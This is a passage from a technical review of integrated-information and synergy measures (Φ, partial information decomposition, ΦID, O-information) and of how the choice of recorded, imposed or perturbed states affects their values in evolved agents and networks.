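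A common shortcut is to consider only bipartitions, which divide the network into two parts. There are 511 of them for ten units and 32,767 for sixteen. This is far fewer than the number of all possible partitions, but it still doubles with each added unit. An analyst who uses only bipartitions can't find a natural division into three or more modules. Balduzzi and Tononi used bipartitions for most of their examples, and they report that the restriction gives a lower bound on the expected value of Φ.

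Without normalisation, the search for the lowest EI only needs to check bipartitions. If two observers each see one part of the network and pool what they see, together they can't be more uncertain about the past of the two parts than they were separately. Merging parts therefore never raises EI, so a bipartition always has the lowest raw value. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* makes the same point about measures of synergy, and counts the faster search as a benefit of dropping normalisation.

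Mediano and colleagues restrict the search further, to bipartitions with equal halves. There are 126 of these for ten units and 6,435 for sixteen, and comparing them requires no normalisation because the parts are all the same size. But this search can make a disconnected network appear integrated. In a network made of a three-unit ring and one idle, unconnected unit, every equal split cuts through the ring and gives a value of 2 bits.

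The fastest shortcut is to skip the search and compute Φ_atom, which Edlund and colleagues suggest for networks that are too large to search. The argument about pooled observers implies that Φ_atom is an upper bound on Φ, because if merging parts never raises EI, the atomic partition, where nothing has been merged, must have the highest EI. Mediano and colleagues also report a proof of this bound, although Edlund and colleagues say that Φ_atom is neither an upper nor a lower bound. *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network* (Arsiwalla and Verschure, 2016) deliberately uses the partition with maximum information, because this avoids both the search and the normalisation and so makes large brain networks manageable. The bound can be very loose: for the two unconnected swapping pairs, Φ_atom is 4 bits and Φ is zero. A low Φ_atom rules out high integration, but integration can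 still be low when Φ_atom is high.

Other shortcuts still search for the weakest partition but avoid checking every candidate. Some measures are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns: adding a unit to a large group contributes no more than adding it to a smaller group inside it. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* proves that the mutual information between two parts at a single moment has this property, so an existing algorithm can find the weakest bipartition without trying them all. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) take the same approach in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, aiming to apply the theory to real neural data. For measures that compare one time step with the next, the algorithm may give only a good approximation. Mediano and colleagues also describe work by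 Toker and Sommer, who used methods for detecting communities in networks to propose a few likely partitions, then took the lowest value among them. This method handled networks of hundreds of units but did not guarantee that the weakest partition was among the candidates.

### How far the measures agree

Kanwal and colleagues compared four measures on the same small networks to see whether the choice of measure matters. They used Boltzmann machines, networks in which each unit takes one of two states with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of all the units' states. A parameter β controls the noise: at β = 0 the units behave at random, and as β increases they follow their inputs more strictly. The networks in the published plots had five units with random weights.

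The four measures were multi-information, SI_atom, geometric integrated information (Φ_G) and what Kanwal and colleagues call total information flow, which equals Φ_atom when the network's statistics don't change over time. Φ_G is the distance between the real network and the closest model in which no unit influences the next state of any other. Units in the model may still be correlated at the same moment, so Φ_G is zero for two units that display the same new coin toss at each step, and it never exceeds I_total. Unlike the other three measures, Φ_G has no direct formula and must be found by numerical search.

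A common intuition is that complexity is low in both frozen and random systems and peaks somewhere between. When all the weights had the same sign, Φ_atom and Φ_G both followed this pattern and stayed close to each other, on average over 100 networks. Multi-information rose steadily with β, and SI fell below zero. This is the same effect as in the locked pair, but with more units. For example, if five units all hold the same lasting fair bit, T is 4, SI is −4 and Φ_atom is zero.

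The agreement was weaker when the networks mixed positive and negative weights. About half the time, the curves looked much as before. In one of the other networks, Φ_atom rose steadily with β while Φ_G fell to zero. In another, Φ_atom exceeded I_total, and in a third, all the measures settled above zero as the noise disappeared. Kanwal and colleagues don't regard this last result as a failure, because a network without noise can still move through a rich cycle of states. They suggest that only a network stuck in a fixed state corresponds to a frozen crystal.

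They describe their findings as a semblance of convergence and Φ_G as a step forward, but they also found a problem with Φ_G. No outside influence acts on a Boltzmann machine, so allowing for correlations from outside should make no difference, and Φ_G should equal Φ_atom. But Φ_G is often lower, because the model's same-moment correlations can account for some of the real influence between units. This led them to question whether I_total should be an upper limit on integration.

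In a broader comparison, however, Mediano and colleagues tested six measures on networks with continuous states and found that no two agreed consistently across all the analyses. The six included SI, stochastic interaction (the EI across a partition, of which Φ_atom is the atomic case) and Φ_G. As the researchers gradually made the random noise reaching the units of a two-unit network more similar, stochastic interaction grew without limit, SI turned negative and Φ_G did not change. The other three fell towards zero, as Mediano and colleagues think a good measure should, because two units driven by identical noise become copies of each other.

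The measures agreed more when the noise was independent and they were used to rank six networks of eight units. A one-way ring came first on four of the six measures, and a fully connected network came last on all of them. But the rankings didn't follow the complexity of the wiring. Four of them correlated at about −0.4 with a standard index of "small-world" structure, which is high for networks that combine tight local clusters with short paths between distant units. One of these four was the ranking by I_total, which Mediano and colleagues included as a control. It was identical to the rankings by two more elaborate measures, Φ_G and a measure of synergy.

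Shared noise probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The measures disagree most about correlations that come from a common source. Boltzmann machines have no such source outside the network, but agents do, because one object can affect several of their sensors at once. It would therefore be risky to assume that a finding with one measure holds with another. Neither study settles which measure is best for trained agents, since none of the networks had a task to perform. Kanwal and colleagues compared the whole with its individual units, and Mediano and colleagues used equal halves, so neither study carried out the full search for the weakest partition.

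### What IIT 3.0 counts instead

All of these measures quantify how much information carries over from one state to the next. Version 3.0 of integrated information theory (IIT 3.0) is used instead to identify groups of units whose causes and effects cannot be reduced to those of smaller groups. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, applied it to evolved agents that catch or avoid falling blocks. The calculation starts from a table of the probabilities that the network moves from each possible state to each other state.

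The analyst takes a group of units and works out what its current state implies about the network's possible past and future states. The analyst then cuts the group's connections where the cut makes the least difference and measures how far the implied probabilities shift. This distance is the group's lowercase φ. If it is greater than zero, the group specifies a "concept", a set of causes and effects that the group has only as a whole. A group can specify at most one concept, the one with the highest φ. In these agents, only hidden units can form concepts, because sensors receive nothing from inside the network and motors send nothing back to it. Four hidden units can form 15 different groups, so there are at most 15 concepts.

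Capital Φ is calculated for a whole set of units and all of its concepts. The analyst divides the set in two, removes the influence of one part on the other in one direction only, and measures how much the collection of concepts changes. Φ is the smallest change that any such division produces, and the main complex is the set with the highest Φ. Since these values depend on the network's current state, Albantakis and colleagues average them over the states an agent passes through during its trials, weighted by how often each occurs.

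Because the cut runs in one direction only, a network in which signals only flow forward always has a Φ of zero. Such a network can always be divided so that one part sends nothing to the other, and removing that part's influence changes nothing. The delay network has a Φ of 1 bit on the earlier measure but zero in IIT 3.0. Its hidden unit still specifies a concept because its state constrains both the sensor's past and the motor's future. Albantakis and colleagues therefore report the number of concepts in the whole network as well as Φ, which lets them distinguish agents that improved by evolving feedback from agents that improved with separate forward-only circuits.

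*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* changed the theory again. A system's value for a given partition is now the smaller of two numbers: how much the partition weakens the system's link to a past state, and how much it weakens its link to a future state. Values of Φ from different versions of the theory are therefore not comparable, even for the same network in the same state.

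## Separating synergy from redundancy

Two units can repeat each other, so that reading either one gives an observer everything the pair carries, or complement each other, so that the observer learns something only by reading both. People call both "integration". *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) separates "integration-as-oneness" from "integration-as-cooperation" because damage affects them differently. A network can lose one of two units that repeat each other and keep the information, but if the units complement each other, losing either one destroys what they carried together.

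Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the difference between synergy and redundancy with two letters. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic because neither letter is useful alone. If both contain the same plain message, it is redundant because either letter is enough. Multi-information doesn't distinguish such cases. It is 1 bit both for two units that hold the same fair bit and for three units where two hold independent fair bits and the third is on only when they differ. Whole-minus-sum information doesn't separate synergy from redundancy either, because it gives only their net value.

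### Three equations for four unknowns

Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to measure the two separately. The analyst picks a target Y and two sources, X₁ and X₂, and splits the information that the sources carry about the target into four terms. Redundancy (Red) is what each source carries on its own, unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) is what only one of them carries, and synergy (Syn) is what only the two together provide:

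I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations. There are three of them and four unknowns, so the data alone do not determine the answer. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

Red − Syn = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y).

Shannon's theory therefore fixes the difference between redundancy and synergy but not the size of either. If we add half a bit to both and subtract half a bit from each unique term, all three equations still hold. To get a single answer, a researcher has to supply a formula for Red, called a redundancy function.

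The choice is not completely free. If none of the four terms may be negative, then, as Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, show, redundancy has to lie between two limits:

max(0, I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y)) ≤ Red ≤ min(I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)).

The simplest redundancy function, the minimum-mutual-information rule, sets Red to the upper limit.

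The choice of redundancy measure doesn't matter when the lower and upper limits on redundancy are equal, as they are in two small cases. In XOR, the sources are independent fair bits and the target is 1 only when they differ. Each source alone carries 0 bits about the target, and the two together carry 1 bit. Both limits are 0, so there is no redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. In the second case, both sources and the target are the same fair bit. Each source alone carries 1 bit about the target, and so do the two together. Both limits are 1 bit, so there is 1 bit of redundancy and no unique information or synergy.

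In the two-bit copy, the sources are again independent fair bits, but the target is the pair of them. Each source carries 1 bit about the target and together they carry 2, so the equations allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit, with an equal amount of synergy. With no redundancy, each source provides 1 unique bit, and with 1 bit of redundancy, neither provides any unique information. The minimum rule gives 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy, even though the sources share no information.

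The problem with the coins also arises for the pair of separate units that each copy themselves. If the sources are the units' present states and the target is their joint next state, the pair is a two-bit copy, so the minimum rule would give 1 bit of synergy between two units that never interact.

### The objection and the rival rules

Malte Harder and colleagues used the two-bit copy to criticize Williams and Beer's own redundancy function, I_min. For each value of the target, I_min takes the smallest amount of information that any source gives about it, then averages these amounts. Each source gives 1 bit about each of the four values, so I_min also gives a redundancy of 1 bit, even though one source reveals only the first half of the target and the other only the second half. Harder and colleagues concluded that I_min compares how much information the sources carry, but not whether it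 is the same information. The minimum rule, which Adam Barrett later introduced for Gaussian variables (those with a joint bell-curve distribution), has the same weakness.

One proposed remedy is the identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target consists of just those sources. A weaker version requires only that independent sources have no redundancy about such a target.

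Some researchers reject even the weaker version. The outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 could be labelled A, B, C and D, and nothing in the probabilities would then show that the target has two halves. If the first bit is 0, it rules out C and D, and if the second bit is 0, it rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so perhaps the two bits do share some information about the target. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the target depends on the sources, not from any correlation between them. The idea is easier to accept for an AND gate. When both inputs are 0, either one alone establishes that the output is 0, even if the inputs are independent.

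Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best. Five of them show the range of answers.

| Rule | How it finds redundancy | XOR | Identical sources | Two-bit copy | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum mutual information | takes the smaller of the two mutual informations | 0 | 1 | 1 | compares amounts only |
| I_min | takes the smallest amount for each target value, then averages | 0 | 1 | 1 | compares amounts only |
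| BROJA | compares how useful each source is for decisions about the target | 0 | 1 | 0 | works for two sources only |
| I_ccs | counts changes in surprise that the sources have in common | 0 | 1 | 0 | allows negative terms |
| I_sx | measures what one learns from "at least one source has its actual value" | −0.585 | 1 | 0.415 | allows negative terms |

An example explains the last row. Suppose both bits of the two-bit copy are 0 and an observer learns only that at least one of them is 0. Three of the four outcomes remain, so the probability of the true one rises from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. With XOR, the same hint leaves 00, 01 and 10, and only the first gives the correct output. The probability of the correct output therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of 0.585 bits. Supporters of such rules interpret a negative value as misinformation, since the hint is true but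 makes the observer less confident of the right answer. A drawback is that XOR, the standard example of synergy, has only 0.415 bits of synergy under these rules.

BROJA, named for its inventors' initials, counts mechanistic redundancy in some cases but not others. It assigns 0.311 bits of redundancy to an AND gate with independent fair inputs but none to the two-bit copy.

### Axioms that contradict each other

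A cleverer formula won't settle the dispute, because some of the properties that people want are incompatible. Matthias and colleagues prove this for three properties carried over from ordinary mutual information:

- No term is negative.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule: redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about one part, plus redundancy about the other part once the first is known.

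The proof needs only two independent fair bits, S₁ and S₂, as sources and a target made up of S₁ and X, the XOR of the two bits. Suppose redundancy is calculated first for S₁ and then for X given S₁. The source S₂ carries no information about S₁, so the sources have no redundancy about it. Once S₁ is known, the source S₁ adds no information about X, so there is no redundancy there either, and the total is 0 bits. In the reverse order, neither source alone carries information about X, but once X is known, each source determines S₁, so the total is 1 bit. The total redundancy therefore depends on the order in which the two parts of the target are considered.

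The identity property leads to a different conflict when there are three sources. Suppose the sources are two independent fair bits and their XOR, and the target is all three bits together. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy, so the sources must have some redundancy if no term is negative. But any two of the bits are independent and determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of any pair, and the weaker identity property then forbids redundancy in every pair. This conflict doesn't arise with two sources, where BROJA satisfies all the properties involved. However, anyone who rejects the minimum rule because of the two-bit copy must accept that, with more than two sources, either some terms become negative or the result depends on labels.

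Liardi and colleagues checked which rules satisfy which properties and used an automatic theorem prover to find which properties can coexist. BROJA satisfies 16, the most of any rule, but no rule satisfies as many as the known theorems permit. They advise choosing a rule to suit the question. For example, an analyst who wants to treat the terms as quantities that could be transmitted needs them to be non-negative, while one with noisy recordings needs a rule for which small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the results. For the past and joint future of two units, they suggest that an analyst might reasonably expect independent units to show only unique information, which counts against the minimum rule.

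### How far agreement in practice helps

Defenders of PID, including Riedl and Rosas, reply that many of the rules agree on realistic data. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing a rule from knowledge of the problem and then testing whether the conclusion depends on it. A mathematical result partly supports the claim that the rules agree. For two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target variable, the minimum rule gives the same decomposition as I_min, BROJA and the rule that Harder and colleagues proposed.

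That result is less reassuring for networks, where the target is often the joint next state of several units rather than a single variable. The two-bit copy is a target of this kind. Robustness tests also depend on which rules are compared. Riedl and Rosas cite a study of language-model agents working in groups that used both I_min and the minimum rule. Both rules give 1 redundant bit for the two-bit copy, so their agreement does not answer the objection.

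Some claims don't depend on the choice of rule. Since Red − Syn is fixed, the minimum rule, which puts redundancy at its upper limit, also puts synergy at its upper limit. If it gives zero synergy, so does every other rule with non-negative terms. If it gives a positive value, other rules may still give zero. The lower limit on synergy is the amount by which the joint information exceeds the sum of the separate informations, which is 1 bit for XOR and 0 for the two-bit copy. Reporting both limits seems more honest than reporting one number from a contested rule, at least where the two are far apart.

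### Splitting the future as well

PID has a single target, which is awkward for a network whose units are both sources and targets. In the separate pair, each unit keeps its own bit, and in the swapping pair, each unit copies the other's. The joint next state of both pairs therefore contains the same two bits, in a different order. A PID that ignores which unit holds which bit gives both pairs the same result, although the units exchange information only in the swapping pair.

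*Beyond integrated information* (2019) introduced integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which splits the future in the same way as the present. For two units, information can be redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2 or synergistic now, and any of the four at the next step, which gives 16 terms. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) describes ΦID as the product of two PIDs, one for what the sources carry about the targets and one for what the targets carry about the sources.

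Redundancy-to-redundancy is information that both units carry now and both still carry at the next step. The locked pair, in which both units hold the same lasting bit, has 1 bit of it and nothing else. Synergy-to-synergy is information that only the two units together carry, both now and at the next step. Suppose that at each step unit 1 takes the value of a new coin toss, and unit 2 takes the same value if the units matched before and the opposite value if they differed. Neither unit's present state helps predict the next state of either unit, but one bit persists, which is whether the two units match.

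The terms between unique parts describe storage and transfer. If the chosen rule treats independent bits as having nothing in common, the separate pair stores 1 bit in each unit and the swapping pair transfers 1 bit in each direction.

Solving for all 16 values takes 16 equations. Nine come from the mutual information between unit 1, unit 2 or the pair at one time and unit 1, unit 2 or the pair at the next. An ordinary redundancy function supplies another six, three forward in time and three backward. The last is a formula for the redundancy-to-redundancy term. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) states that these choices determine every term. ΦID therefore depends on the disputed choice of redundancy function, and also on the choice of formula for redundancy-to-redundancy.

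Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) separates kinds of information that older measures add together. *DIPHINE* (2026), which presents a neural-network estimator for ΦID, lists transfer entropy among the measures that are sums of ΦID terms. Transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 is the sum of four terms, two that start as information unique to unit 1 and two that start as synergy. If the two units' present states are independent fair bits and unit 2's next state is their XOR, the transfer entropy is 1 bit, even though unit 1 alone carries no information about unit 2's next state.

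### Adding back what was subtracted twice

ΦID also identifies the term behind the negative values of whole-minus-sum information. The network's total includes redundancy-to-redundancy once, but the formula subtracts it twice, once for each unit. Writing out all 16 terms and cancelling gives

SI = (nine other terms) − (redundancy-to-redundancy).

The nine are the seven terms with synergy at either time and the two transfers from one unit to the other. Adding the subtracted term back gives a corrected value, often written Φ_R:

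Φ_R = SI + (redundancy-to-redundancy).

For the locked pair, Φ_R is −1 + 1 = 0. The separate pair stays at 0 and the swapping pair at 2, because neither has redundancy to add back. Φ_R is also 0 for two units that display the same new coin toss at each step, where Φ_atom gave 1 bit. Φ_R still does not measure synergy alone, since all of the swapping pair's 2 bits are transfers.

Φ_R depends on only one disputed term, but the individual terms are much more sensitive to the choice of rule. Suppose an analyst applies the minimum rule throughout to the separate pair, setting redundancy-to-redundancy to the smallest information that either unit's present state carries about either unit's next state. Solving the 16 equations then gives 2 bits of synergy-to-synergy, even though the units never interact, and four terms of −1 bit each. These errors cancel in Φ_R, which is 0, but an analyst who looked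 only at synergy-to-synergy would wrongly conclude that the units are synergistic.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) identifies a "synergistic core" in language models using persistent synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a text. According to Riedl and Rosas, the paper used the minimum rule. Some of the synergy it found between two heads could therefore come from the persistence of each head's own activity.

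### Networks with more than a few units

With three sources, one source can also hold information that the other two provide only when read together. Such combinations make the number of PID terms grow quickly, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. Ordinary mutual information gives only 63 equations for six sources. ΦID squares the number of terms, which gives 324 for three units and about 61 trillion for six. Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables.

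*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) presents another possible obstacle. It constructs two three-source systems that have identical terms under a broad class of rules but carry different total amounts of information, so under those rules the terms can't always add up to the total.

Most studies of larger networks therefore compute smaller decompositions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues decompose every pair of heads and average over all the pairs that include a given head. Pairwise averages miss any synergy that needs three or more units. For example, if a target is the XOR of three independent fair bits, no pair of them carries any information about it. Averaging also dilutes synergy that is confined to a few pairs. In a network of 1,000 units, a pair with 1 bit of synergy adds only about 0.001 bits to each member's average. A pair can also appear synergistic only because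 the analysis leaves out a third unit. Two units might jointly determine an XOR whose result a third unit already holds, so that information can be recovered from the network without the pair.

Decomposing all groups of three or four units captures some higher-order synergy but misses synergy among larger groups, and it has the same problem with units outside each group. The number of groups also grows quickly with group size. A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

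Another option is to calculate only selected terms, such as the information that all the sources share. This works well for a precise hypothesis, but it can't reveal an unexpected kind of cooperation among the terms left out. Riedl and Rosas also describe a cheaper screen that starts from a chosen signal V of the whole system:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X^k_t; V_{t+1}).

A positive Ψ means the signal predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of the parts can explain. Redundancy lowers Ψ, as it does SI. Suppose V consists of two lasting bits, one that two units hold only jointly and one that three other units each hold. Then Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, which fails to reveal the synergy.

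O-information, which Fernando Rosas and others introduced in 2019, avoids redundancy functions altogether. For n units it is

Ω(X) = (n − 2) H(X) + Σ_i [H(X^i) − H(X^{−i})],

where X^{−i} is the joint state of every unit except i. Positive values mean that redundancy dominates and negative values that synergy does. Three copies of one fair bit give +1, and two independent fair bits with their XOR give −1. The formula needs only 2n + 1 entropies and no target, so it can handle far more units than PID, although estimating the joint entropies still takes a lot of data. But it reports only the balance. A network made of the three copies and the XOR trio side by side has an O-information of zero, the same as six units that are completely independent. It also gives zero for two identical units and an independent third, because it ignores dependence that is confined to one pair. When its inputs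 are the units' states at a single moment, it can't show whether the redundancy or synergy lasts until the next step.

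## Choosing the data: task runs, task-free activity or perturbation

Φ, synergy and predictive information are all functions of probabilities, and an analyst has to get those probabilities from somewhere. For a network that moves from one state to the next, the probability of two successive states is a product:

p(x_t, x_{t+1}) = p(x_t) × p(x_{t+1} | x_t).

Here p(x_{t+1} | x_t) is the probability of each next state given the present state, which in a closed network depends only on the wiring and the units' rules. The distribution p(x_t) describes how often each state occurs, which depends on what the network was doing during the recording or on which states an experimenter imposed. A value in bits therefore depends on both the network and the distribution of states.

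### One gate on four sets of data

Suppose a hidden unit M computes s₁ AND s₂, so it is on only when both sensors are on. If the sensors are independent fair coins, M is on a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The sensors determine M completely, so M carries 0.811 bits about them. Each sensor alone shares 0.311 bits with M. Under the minimum rule, the redundancy is therefore 0.311 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy.

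In a task where the two sensors always agree, the same unit carries 1 bit about them. Either sensor alone provides the whole bit, so all of it is redundant. The choice of redundancy rule doesn't affect this, because the upper and lower limits on redundancy are both 1 bit.

| Sensor states in the data | Total | Redundant | Synergistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent and fair | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
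| Fair, agreeing nine times in ten | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Fair, always agreeing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never both on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

M computes AND in every row. Someone who saw only the rows where the sensors agree could reasonably conclude that M copies one sensor, which would describe its behavior in that task accurately but get the mechanism wrong.

The last row describes a real case. The agents that Albantakis and colleagues evolved to catch or avoid falling blocks have two sensors separated by a one-unit gap, so only a block at least three units wide can switch both on. In one task, the agents had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks two units wide. An AND unit would have stayed off throughout and carried no information. In another task, the blocks to avoid were three units wide, so the same AND unit could have identified them in a single step.

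### The options

Measures of function need activity data, unlike structural measures such as that of Heesom-Green and colleagues. There are five common ways to get this data.

| Data | Suits | Costs | Distorts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs of the task | describing the network in use | long records, because some states are rare | the agent's own skill affects which states occur |
| New instances of the task | checking that a value isn't peculiar to one maze or data set | a supply of fresh instances | little, if their statistics match the old ones |
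| Spontaneous or noise-driven activity | studying activity without behaviour; baselines | little | input no longer responds to the agent's actions |
| All states with equal probability | describing what the mechanism could do | the number of states doubles with each binary unit | states that never occur count as much as common ones |
| Perturbing and recording | separating cause from correlation | many reruns and control over single units | the network may enter states it never meets in use |

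Edlund and colleagues measured each controller in mazes it had not encountered before. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment and generated 20 random mazes for each round of measurement. Using new mazes keeps the measured value from depending on one particular sequence of doors, and a program can easily generate them. New inputs are harder to obtain for a network trained on a fixed collection of examples.

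In task runs, an agent's behavior affects the data used to measure its complexity. A poor agent that gets stuck against a wall receives the same readings over and over. Its record has little entropy, so any mutual information computed from it must be low, regardless of what its wiring could do with richer input. A good agent keeps moving and passes through more states. Part of the rise in a measure during adaptation could therefore come from more varied data rather than from the controller. One check would be to play the same sensor record to both controllers, although neither agent's actions would then affect what it senses.

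### Imposed states and observed states

Balduzzi and Tononi avoid this problem by starting the network in every possible state with equal probability. They argue that an analyst should rule out no state in advance. In one of their examples, three AND gates each read the other two. If the network enters the state 001, it must have come from 110, which rules out seven of the eight possible previous states and gives 3 bits of information. Four states lead to 000, so entering 000 gives only 1 bit. The average over all eight starting states is 2 bits.

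If the same gates run by themselves, all three are off within two steps and stay off, unless they start from 111, in which case they all stay on. A recording of the settled network has no entropy, so every measure computed from it is zero, while the other task-free procedure gives 2 bits.

The equal weights apply only to the states the experimenter imposes. As *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* explains, the states that follow still depend on the network's own transition probabilities. For example, an AND gate with random inputs is on only a quarter of the time. For a network in a larger environment, Balduzzi and Tononi treat outside inputs as noise and average over all possible inputs with equal weight. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate what the network contributes, but it also removes any structure the environment has.

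For practical reasons, Barrett and Seth computed Φ from the states that a system actually passes through instead of from imposed ones. Equal probability is easy to define for units that are either on or off, but there is no unique maximum-entropy distribution for units whose activity can be any number. It is also unclear how to impose a starting condition on a system whose next state depends on more than its present one. Barrett and Seth saw no obvious way to choose between randomising all the past states independently, randomising only the latest and setting the others to zero, and randomising one and using a model to fill in the rest.

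In principle, intervention is unnecessary if a recording is long enough for the system to visit every state many times, because the states can then be weighted equally in the calculation. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* calls such a recording nearly impossible for a real nervous system, because some states may not occur in any reasonable period of observation.

Switching to observed states also changes what Φ means. Barrett and Seth describe their version as a measure of process, or what the system has done, whereas the imposed version is closer to a measure of capacity, or what it could do. Mediano and colleagues similarly call the observed version a measure "not of mechanism, but of dynamics". Barrett and Seth add that the distinction blurs over long recordings of systems that eventually visit all their states. A longer recording doesn't help with the AND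 unit whose sensors always agree, because the states in which they differ never occur.

In Barrett and Seth's simulations, the two approaches gave similar values in most cases. Their networks had continuous states, so instead of making all states equally probable, Barrett and Seth let the units vary independently, each with the mean and variance it had in the network's own activity. But these networks were linear, so each input had the same effect whatever the other inputs were, and nothing in them behaved like an AND gate. Trained networks are rarely linear, so the agreement may not hold for them.

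Using observed states requires the statistics of the recording to stay constant. Barrett and Seth suggest removing slow trends or cutting the record into short windows to achieve this. An analyst would also have to freeze a network that is still learning. A closed deterministic system that settles into one state, like the three AND gates, has no variation to measure, although an agent's environment will usually supply some.

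Edlund and colleagues define Φ for both distributions and use the observed one because their data come from a moving agent. Albantakis and colleagues combine the two. Their transition table covers all 256 possible states of the agent's eight units, but they average only over the states that occurred in 128 trials of the task.

Such a combination can give odd results, for example if one applies the same averaging to Balduzzi and Tononi's effective information for the AND unit M. When M is on, only one of the four sensor states could have caused it, which gives 2 bits. When M is off, three remain, which gives 0.415 bits. With all sensor states equally likely, M is on a quarter of the time and the average is 0.811 bits, as before. In the task where the sensors always agree, M is on half the time and the average is about 1.21 bits, although a unit with two states can carry at most 1 bit. The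 excess arises because the calculation counts M as ruling out sensor states that never occur in the task. Albantakis and colleagues use a different distance between distributions, so their results would not include this figure, but their values also compare what happened with states that may never happen.

### Perturbing and recording

When the sensors always agree, no recording can show whether M computes AND or OR or copies one of the sensors, because all three produce the same record. Two interventions are enough to distinguish them. The experimenter switches s₁ off while s₂ is on, then switches s₂ off while s₁ is on. An AND unit is off both times, an OR unit is on both times, and a copying unit is off only when the sensor it copies is off.

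*Measuring information integration* (Tononi and Sporns, 2003) defines an early version of Φ based on perturbation. Its measure of effective information captures all the causal interactions that can occur between two parts of a system, and Φ is the smallest amount of effective information that two complementary parts can exchange. Computing effective information requires perturbing one part in every possible way and recording how the other responds. Barrett and Seth consider this infeasible outside simulation for all but trivial systems, because it requires repeated, reversible control over arbitrary groups of units.

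An artificial network runs in simulation, so an experimenter can easily control its state, and the main obstacle is the number of states. The maze agent's twelve bits have 4,096 states, which a computer can go through almost instantly. A network of 300 binary units has about 2 × 10^90, so the experimenter would have to sample them and would again face the problem of choosing which states to use.

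Perturbing a network can be worthwhile even when recordings are plentiful. Balduzzi and Tononi found that networks with identical or similar activity can differ in Φ because their causal architectures differ. Networks that only copy or replay earlier activity have low Φ, which a recording of the activity alone might not reveal.

An experimenter can also perturb a network during a task run by flipping one unit at one moment and comparing what follows with an undisturbed run from the same starting point. This keeps the other units in states that occur in use, at least at first. But one flipped bit can send the maze agent the wrong way, and from then on the two runs differ partly because the agent is in a different place.

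### The case for task-free data

Researchers who want to know what a network can do have good reason to look beyond task runs, because a controller may contain a circuit for a situation that never arose during recording. Only imposed states or perturbations are sure to activate that circuit.

Task-free data also seem better for comparing networks across tasks. If a maze agent scores higher than a block-catching agent when each is recorded at its own task, the difference could come from the tasks rather than the networks. Giving all states equal weight rules out that explanation. The comparison is fair only if the networks have similar numbers of units, because more units allow higher values.

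Edlund and colleagues suggest that a dreaming brain's integrated information could be high and so reflect complex processing in the absence of behaviour. This argument is theoretical, since they recorded no agent in such a state. Their own controllers give it little support, because the main complex usually consisted only of sensors and motors, with the memory bit joining occasionally. If the sensors and motors stopped varying, as in a dream, most of the observed Φ would probably disappear.

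Giving all states equal probability would keep Φ high, but average Φ would be the same whether the agent was dreaming, navigating or doing nothing. The dreaming brain is therefore a reason to record spontaneous activity rather than to weight all states equally.

### The case for task data

The main objection to imposed states is that they may never occur in use. In the falling-block task with narrow blocks, a quarter of the 256 states in the transition table have both sensors on, and the agent never encounters these states. In the maze, if all states were weighted equally, the door sensor would be on half the time, although in use it switches on only in doorways.

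Random sensor input has the same fault and can hide the function a researcher is looking for. If the maze agent's door sensor flickered at random, it would probably overwrite bit 9 after a step or two. The bit's measured memory would then be short, even though the circuit worked well in the maze.

More generally, function is arguably relative to an environment. Seth and Edelman found that the neural complexity of their evolved controllers depended on the environment and on the agent's simulated head and eye. Networks that evolved in rich conditions had higher neural complexity and behaved more flexibly and robustly than those from simple conditions.

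*Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* (2020) reports a similar dependence on social surroundings. The entropy of the simulated agents' neural activity was higher when two agents interacted live than when an agent was alone or faced a "ghost" partner that did not respond to it. A richer environment could make up for the unresponsive partner's effect on neural complexity. However, agents evolved to maximise their neural complexity in that setting behaved more regularly and predictably, so high neural complexity did not guarantee complex behaviour.

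These results make it hard to treat isolation or random input as neutral. Random input is another environment for the network, and usually an unfamiliar one. If functional complexity is the organised processing that a system needs for what it does, task recordings should take priority, because the task defines what the system does. Imposed states are better for claims about the mechanism, such as that M computes AND.

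### Measuring without scores and measuring without behaviour

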